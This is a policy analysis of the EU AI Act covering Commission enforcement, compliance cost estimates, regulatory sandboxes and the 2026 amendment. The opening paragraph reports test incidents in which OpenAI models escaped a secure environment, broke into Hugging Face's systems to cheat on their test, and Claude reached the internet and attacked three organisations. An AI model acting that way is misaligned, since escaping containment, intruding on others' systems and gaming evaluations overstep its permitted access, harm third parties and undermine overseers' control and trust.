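By the time the AI Office sent these letters, it had a more urgent problem. In July, two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, escaped from a secure test environment. They reached the internet through an unknown flaw in another company's software, then broke into Hugging Face's live systems to cheat on the test they were taking. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

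| Date in 2026 | What the Commission did |
|---|---|
| 11 September | A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models |
| By 9 October | Demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| By late November | Asked both companies for further details |
| By 6 December | Was still assessing their replies |

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports the September warning, and *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports the October demand. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Office later asked how many incidents there had been, what effects they had in the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk. The Commission also asked about reports that new models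 are becoming technically harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal case or a fine against OpenAI or Anthropic.

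The Act may not cover either incident, because both happened during tests and it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official accepted that the Act doesn't cover the testing phase, but argued that it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Both arguments come from Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report.

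The virus comparison is a reason to hold somebody responsible, but it doesn't show why this law applies. The exemption depends on whether a model has reached the market, and breaking into someone else's computers doesn't put a model on the market.

The Commission has a stronger argument when a model was already on sale. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU, it had that duty in July, and an inadequately secured test could be evidence of a breach. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is much weaker for the unreleased research model that took part in the intrusion.

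The duties applied in July, but the Commission's power to impose fines began only on 2 August, so a company could also dispute a fine for earlier conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that poor security or risk assessment continued after that date.

The escapes have given the Commission good reasons to examine how both companies secure the models they sell, even if it can't fine anyone for the escapes themselves. It can do this without settling where the research exemption ends.

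### Is enforcement too weak?

The open letter that The Future Society and other organisations sent to EU leaders in November 2026 also called for tougher enforcement. Its supporters included two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they argued that the latest models had gained dangerous hacking abilities, and wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

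The Commission denies that the Act is toothless. Regnier said in September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". In October, Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps to make companies comply.

Four months is too short to judge the AI Office by its fines. It sent its first requests within about three weeks and asked for more when the answers were inadequate, which is a reasonable start for a new supervisor. But it has mostly collected the companies' own accounts. The letter's argument for evaluations is more persuasive than its argument for fines, because an evaluation would give the Office evidence that didn't come from the developer.

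A bigger worry is that enforcement will be too slow. The Commission opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, against X, in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. If a case against OpenAI opened in January 2027 and took as long, it would end in early 2029, when the models involved would probably be long out of date. The Commission could act sooner if an evaluation raised serious concerns, because it can require safeguards without first imposing a fine.

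High maximum fines don't make up for a small chance of getting caught. If a company with a turnover of €50 billion sees a one-in-ten chance of being fined the maximum 3% of turnover, its expected cost is €150 million, or 0.3% of turnover. More inspectors would probably deter it more than a higher maximum fine.

Data protection law shows how enforcement can fail even with large fines. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU office usually leads cross-border cases. Ireland therefore became the lead supervisor for Meta, Google and TikTok, and critics accused it for years of being slow and lenient. The other national authorities can overrule the lead authority through their joint board, and they have overruled Ireland. Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, but raised the fine to €225 million after the board's decision in 2021. In 2023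 the board made Ireland fine Meta €1.2 billion in a case where Ireland had proposed no fine.

The AI Act avoids part of this problem. It has no lead authority, so Spain can act against a CV tool on the Spanish market without waiting for the provider's home country. The 2026 amendment also moved supervision of many of the largest technology companies' AI systems to Brussels, where no single government can delay a case.

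However, enforcement for those systems now depends entirely on the Commission. Data protection authorities must be fully independent, while the AI Office is part of an institution that also promotes investment in AI and negotiates trade with the United States, where most leading developers are based. If the Commission delays a case for political reasons, no national authority can take it over. Under the four-month deadline, the AI Office must at least give a national authority its reasons for not acting.

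The claim that enforcement is weak is best supported at national level, where 18 countries had not appointed all the required authorities ten months after the deadline. As the Commission says, effective enforcement depends on governments appointing these authorities and giving them enough resources.

### Twenty-seven readings of one law

Companies that sell across borders worry less that nobody will enforce the Act than that 27 countries will enforce it differently. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* found that the guidance and standards needed for consistent application were progressing slowly. In recital 4 of the amendment, Parliament and the Council also warn against inconsistent interpretations and divergent enforcement.

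Spain's authority might accept the five-point gap between men and women in the CV company's bias test, Germany's might ask for another test on German data, and Poland's might order the company to withdraw the tool. Although all three would be applying the same article, the company would again face different requirements in different countries, which the Commission wanted to prevent in 2021.

Under the Act, other countries can object to the Polish decision, and the Commission can settle the matter. This procedure doesn't cover the German decision, because a request for more evidence doesn't restrict the product and so nobody has to notify it. Yet a dozen such requests could cost a small company more than a ban in one small market. The Commission also can't use the objection procedure to make a passive authority act.

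National authorities can run joint investigations, but the AI Board only advises and coordinates. The GDPR's board can issue binding decisions when national authorities disagree. Legislators could give the AI Board a similar power over disputes about high-risk systems. This would address part of industry's complaint and let stricter authorities challenge a lenient one, though companies might have to wait longer for a decision.

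These differences are still mostly a prediction, since no authority can enforce the high-risk requirements before December 2027. Standards and guidelines could prevent many of them if they are published in time. Differences in staffing will be harder to remove, because each government decides how much to spend on its own authorities. A company might face close questioning in Denmark and none in Bulgaria, and applicants in the two countries would get different protection against the same tool.

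## What compliance costs and whether it slows innovation

Industry groups complain that the Act costs companies too much and that Europe will get less AI because of it. Estimates of the cost of compliance for one high-risk product range from about €10,000 to €400,000. Most of that difference comes from which costs each estimate includes.

### One-off, yearly and per-system costs

The maker of the CV tool pays once to set up its quality management system and then every year to keep it running. For each tool it sells, it also pays for documentation, bias tests and a conformity assessment.

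Only part of this spending is new. A careful company tests its software and keeps records anyway, and economists leave such "business as usual" spending out of the cost of a law. If the company spends €40,000 on testing and documenting its tool but would have spent €32,000 without the Act, the Act costs the company €8,000, even though the Act requires all of the work.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, as restated in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), estimated that a company following standard business procedures would pay at most about €10,000 for a high-risk system. Some would pay another €3,000 to €7,500 to have the system verified. For all providers together, the Commission expected costs of €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. For deployers, the memorandum to the 2021 proposal estimated that staff time for human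 oversight would cost €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

### Why the Commission's figures may be too low

By November 2025 the Commission was less sure of its numbers. It said in the staff paper that no reliable calculation of compliance costs existed because most of the Act did not yet apply.

The 2021 figures were based on the assumption that companies would have harmonised standards to follow. To find out how costs would change without them, the Commission surveyed companies that had promised to meet some of the Act's requirements early, and received 44 replies. A fifth of those that answered the question expected an increase of at least 80%. The Commission calculated an average increase of 34%.

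That average seems to count the 40% of companies that gave no figure as expecting no increase. Excluding them would raise it to about 57%. The published percentages are also consistent with only 15 or 30 companies having answered the question, so neither average is very reliable.

The 2021 assessment also left out duties that Parliament and the Council added later, such as the AI literacy duty. More than half of the companies surveyed said that uncertainty about this duty had cost them extra. About 36% put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and 8% at more than €100,000. Nearly half of the respondents had over 750 employees, and training more people costs more. The Commission therefore made an assumption, little more than a guess, that the average was up to €1,000 per company.

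### The dispute over €31 billion

The most widely repeated estimate is much higher. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* presents his 2021 report for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He predicted that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. A small firm with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 to make one high-risk product compliant, or about 40% of its profits.

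Mueller took his starting figures from a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, had carried out for the Commission with two consultancies. CEPS objected to how he used them. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the study had estimated an extra cost of 17% for a high-risk system whose maker did none of the required work already. Mueller seems to have applied the 17% to all spending on AI in the EU. If so, his figure of €31 billion implies total spending of about €182 billion.

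CEPS made two main corrections. It counted only high-risk systems, which it assumed to be 10% of the total, because the Act's main requirements apply only to them. It also accounted for the work that most companies already do in part. The table applies both corrections and, for illustration only, assumes that companies already do half of the work.

| Calculation | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
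| 17% of all AI spending | €31 billion |
| 17% of the tenth that goes to high-risk systems | €3.1 billion |
| The same, if companies already do half of the work | €1.6 billion |
| The Commission's own range, including verification | €1 billion to €3 billion |

Mueller's figure, once corrected, is close to the Commission's. CEPS also criticised his claim that more than a third of the economy would count as high-risk, because he had counted whole sectors, such as education, instead of the specific uses listed in Annex III.

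Mueller replied that the debate depends on what fraction of AI systems turns out to be high-risk. That fraction does matter, and it may be higher than CEPS assumed. But even if a quarter of all AI spending went to high-risk systems, the cost would be about €7.8 billion, a quarter of his headline figure. CEPS was defending its own work for the Commission, but it is clearly right on this point. Nobody can test the forecast, because the five years it covered ended before the high-risk requirements applied.

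### One product or four

Mueller's €400,000 figure is easier to defend. CEPS estimated that a completely new quality management system would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. It suspects that Mueller added the highest set-up cost to one year's maintenance, which gives €401,400.

That sum combines a one-off cost with a yearly one and assigns both to a single product. Following the costs over three years is clearer.

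| Company | Total over three years | Cost per product |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a new system, sells one high-risk product | €407,000 to €544,000 | €407,000 to €544,000 |
| Needs a new system, sells four high-risk products | €407,000 to €544,000 | €102,000 to €136,000 |
| Already has a suitable system | The cost of adapting it | Little |

A firm that starts from nothing and sells one product could therefore realistically spend €400,000 on compliance, but the figure is misleading for a typical product. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) still repeats it as a possible compliance cost for some systems.

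The Commission left the cost of quality management systems out of its estimate. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*, Commission staff said that most companies making AI already have one, so counting the cost would be misleading. This is reasonable for a manufacturer of medical scanners, which needs such a system under medical device law, but much less convincing for a software start-up with ten employees. If the start-up has sales of €1 million a year, the lower cost estimate would equal about 14% of its sales over three years, compared with 0.3% for a company with sales of €50 million.

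### The cost for large models

For developers of the largest models, compliance costs are small compared with what they spend on the models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated these costs at 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment needed to build a model.

The group assumed that evaluating the smallest model it considered would require the developer to employ five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries. With outside evaluation, documentation and quality management, the total came to about €820,000 on an investment of €61 million. For GPT-4, the total was about €1 million on an investment of €457 million.

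These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they rest on Parliament's draft rules, not the duties legislators finally adopted. The Future Society also counted the full price of computer chips as part of the investment, although developers can reuse them for later models, and this lowers the percentages. But even if the investment in GPT-4 had been only a tenth as large, compliance would have cost about 2% of it. The group wanted stricter rules for large models, and its estimate supports its view that developers could afford them. The estimate does not include indirect costs, such as the slower approvals Google feared.

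### What companies say about the cost

More recent evidence comes from companies that have started to prepare. For *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas carried out 15 interviews with companies and civil society organisations in September and October 2025, and then held a workshop. The companies complained most about having to document the same things twice.

The online bank N26 said that about 90% of the Act's conformity assessment overlapped with German rules on risk management in banks. This suggests that the Act requires little new from the bank, though the bank may still have to document the same work again in another form. The Act removes some of this duplication, because banks can meet most of the quality management duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

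Maria Zerhusen of the recruitment company Empion called the requirements "by no means unfeasible" and said that documentation had always been part of good engineering. But she also called compliance virtually impossible for smaller companies, saying they would have to read about a thousand pages. The Act fills 144 pages in the Official Journal, though guidelines and standards add many more. Both of her remarks can be true if small firms find it harder to work out what the law requires than to do the tests.

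Compliance takes staff time as well as money. At Tiplu, which makes medical software, the head of compliance spent about a year and a half working through the Act with one of the company's machine learning developers, who could have used that time to improve the product.

Interviewees also thought the Act would give large companies an advantage over small ones. Large companies have legal departments, and customers tend to assume that products from well-known suppliers comply. One interviewee added that companies that prepare early lose out to rivals that wait for enforcement.

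These interviews show what kinds of cost arise, but not how common or large they are. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *How the AI Act can be simplified without losing its protective effect* says the German AI Association, an industry group, gave the researchers access to its network, so companies with complaints may have been more likely to take part.

A small survey suggests that many firms have not yet spent much on compliance. In *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), seven of 15 respondents reported spending less than ten hours a month on obligations such as the AI Act and the GDPR. At the €40 an hour that the Commission uses for such work, that is less than €4,800 a year. But only one organisation had fully put its internal requirements into practice, so most of the work was probably still to come.

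### Does the Act slow innovation?

A law can hold back innovation even if complying with it costs little, because companies may avoid anything they think it might forbid. The AI Act's effect on innovation is hard to separate from the effects of Europe's other laws and its economy.

Critics of the Act often cite Mario Draghi's report for the Commission, *The future of European competitiveness*. The European Parliamentary Research Service quotes its warning that too much regulation can make EU companies less competitive, partly because rules accumulate and raise the cost of entering a market. Draghi counted around 100 EU laws on technology, but he also blamed a shortage of venture capital and a divided single market. The report makes a serious argument about the combined burden of EU rules. It contains no evidence of the Act's own effects, and it appeared in September 2024, a month after the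 Act entered into force and before any of its duties applied.

In a 2022 survey by appliedAI and several national AI associations, half of 113 start-ups expected the Act to slow innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering giving up AI development or leaving the EU. They were responding to a draft of the Act, and those considering these steps may not take them. When the European Commission asked smaller companies in 2025 what they found difficult, 30% named uncertainty about what the law covers and which rules apply, while 12% named a lack of resources. If these answers are typical, clear guidance would help many smaller companies more than cheaper procedures would.

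Investment figures look worse for Europe, but they are weak evidence of the Act's effect. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. The Act is not British or Chinese law, so it cannot be the main reason other places attract so much less money than the United States. It could still make the EU's position somewhat worse. Several of the people Hacker, Kilian and Costas interviewed said investors had become more sceptical, but the study contains no investment figures to support this. A better test would compare European start-ups that build high-risk systems with similar ones that don't, before and after December 2027.

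The interviews do show one effect that no other law explains. Some companies said they limit or avoid high-risk systems, a category that exists only because of the Act, even when they lose business as a result. Legislators may have wanted some of this caution, since they meant to discourage careless products in sensitive areas, but it can also stop useful ones. The entrepreneur Carsten Kraus described customers who wonder whether they may use a camera that reads a worker's facial expression and stops a machine in time to prevent an accident. The Act's ban on inferring emotions at work has an exception for safety, so the product may well be legal, but a customer who isn't sure might never buy it.

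### Products withheld from Europe

Several large companies have launched AI products late in the EU or not at all, and politicians often mention these cases in debates about the Act. The best-known cases resulted more from other laws than from the Act.

| Product | What happened | Main law involved |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Reached the EU in July 2023, months after its American launch | GDPR: the Irish data protection authority wanted more information |
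| Apple Intelligence | Announced in June 2024, reached iPhones in the EU in April 2025 | Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition on large platforms |
| Meta's Llama model for text and images | Withheld from the EU in July 2024 | GDPR: rules on training with Europeans' data |

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) presents Meta's decision as a response to uncertainty in a policy environment shaped by the AI Act. Meta complained in general terms about unpredictable regulation, but it told the news site Axios that its problem was how to train models on European customers' data under the GDPR. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began more than a year later.

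Companies may have several reasons for delaying a product, and they have an interest in blaming a law they would like to change. Expected duties under the AI Act could have contributed to Meta's decision. Still, these three cases are much better evidence about privacy and competition law than about the AI Act.

### Testing under a regulator's supervision

Legislators expected some of these problems and included a remedy, the regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Ahern traces the idea to Britain's financial regulator, which opened the first sandbox for financial technology in 2016, modelled on clinical trials.

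For the CV company, a sandbox would work like this:

1. The company applies to the national authority, and the two agree on a plan for the tests, their length and the safeguards.
2. The company tests the tool, possibly on real applications, while the authority advises it on what the Act requires.
3. If the company follows the plan and the advice in good faith, the authorities don't fine it for breaking the Act during the tests. It must still pay for any damage it causes.
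4. The authority writes a report at the end, which other authorities and notified bodies must take into account in the company's favour.

Small firms normally take part free of charge and have priority. They mainly get advice, which may be worth a lot to a company that can't afford a specialist lawyer.

Ahern doubts that many companies will apply to join a sandbox. Companies may hesitate to show an unfinished product to the authority that could later investigate them. A sandbox also doesn't relax the rules, and completing one doesn't create a presumption of conformity, while following a harmonised standard does. The German AI Association (2026) therefore asked legislators to grant that presumption to any company that successfully completes a sandbox.

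They had a good reason to refuse. Ahern warns that the authorities running national sandboxes may interpret the Act differently and that companies could look for the most convenient sandbox. If the most lenient authority could give a tool a presumption of conformity, all the others would have to respect it.

According to Ahern, studies have found that investment in financial technology tends to rise where a financial regulator opens a sandbox, although countries that do so may already be more attractive to investors. Policymakers report mixed results on whether financial sandboxes increase competition. Sandboxes also need many staff to help a few firms, and the AI authorities are already short of experts.

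The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives each country until 2 August 2027 to have a regulatory sandbox running, a year longer than before. The rules for recruitment tools begin four months later, so a company that waits for its national sandbox will have very little time to act on the advice. The AI Office is also allowed, but not required, to open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises.

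Companies can also test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox if they have an approved plan and, normally, the consent of the people involved. The amendment extended this option to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

### Lighter rules for smaller firms

The amendment also reduces paperwork for small companies. Before July 2026, only firms with fewer than ten employees could use a simplified quality management system. Now all small and medium-sized companies can, so the CEPS estimate of €193,000 to €330,000 is probably too high for many of them. The Commission expects about 7,000 more companies to benefit.

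Small mid-caps, the next size up, can now use the same simplified form for technical documentation as smaller firms. The German AI Association had complained of a "cliff effect", in which a start-up that hires quickly or raises money loses its privileges before it has built a compliance team. Companies can now keep using that form until they are larger and can better afford the full requirements.

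The Act's relief for small firms doesn't lower the standard that their products must meet. Article 17 requires every provider, regardless of size, to be rigorous enough to ensure that its system complies. This is fair to job applicants, because a biased ranking from a company with eight employees harms them as much as one from a large company. It also limits how much a small firm can save, since simpler forms don't reduce the cost of testing for bias.

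The German AI Association also worries that large customers will use contracts to push their own duties onto small suppliers. In *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026), ACT, a trade group for app developers, welcomes the amendment for addressing several of its members' concerns but says that gaps remain.

### How much the 2026 amendment saves

The Commission estimated that its proposed amendment would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of the estimated savings came from a change that legislators did not fully accept.

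| Proposed change | Commission's calculation | Yearly saving | What legislators adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty on AI literacy | 222,750 companies at €1,000 each | €222.75 million | A weaker duty |
| Delay the high-risk rules | 34% of €200 million to €600 million | €68 million to €204 million | A delay with fixed dates |
| Simplify documents for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies at €2,000 each | €2.5 million | Adopted |
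| Stop registering exempt systems | 1,485 companies at €100 each | €148,500 | Registration on a shorter form |

If the weaker literacy duty and the shorter form save nothing, the Commission's method gives a saving of between about €71 million and €207 million a year. The true saving is probably somewhat higher, because the new literacy duty is easier to meet than the old one. Nearly all of the estimated saving comes from delaying the high-risk rules, and that part will end when the rules begin. It also depends on the doubtful average of 34%.

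The figure for small mid-caps appears to be miscalculated. The Commission starts with 38,000 such companies and assumes that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that a tenth of the developers have to meet the high-risk requirements. Those assumptions give about 520 companies, not 1,250, and a saving of about €1 million.

The proposal had no impact assessment of its own, and the estimate doesn't cover what Parliament and the Council added. Moving machinery to its own sector's law and letting the Commission waive duplicate duties could save manufacturers a lot, but the Commission's table has no figure for either.

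In its statement on the AI proposal, the German AI Association cited savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 as a sign of a heavy burden. That figure covers the Commission's whole digital package, including changes to privacy, data and cybersecurity law.

One of the most disputed changes, ending the registration of exempt systems, offered the smallest saving in the table. The Commission calculated that registering an exempt system takes a company two and a half hours. Parliament and the Council kept the register, giving up a saving of about €100 for each provider.
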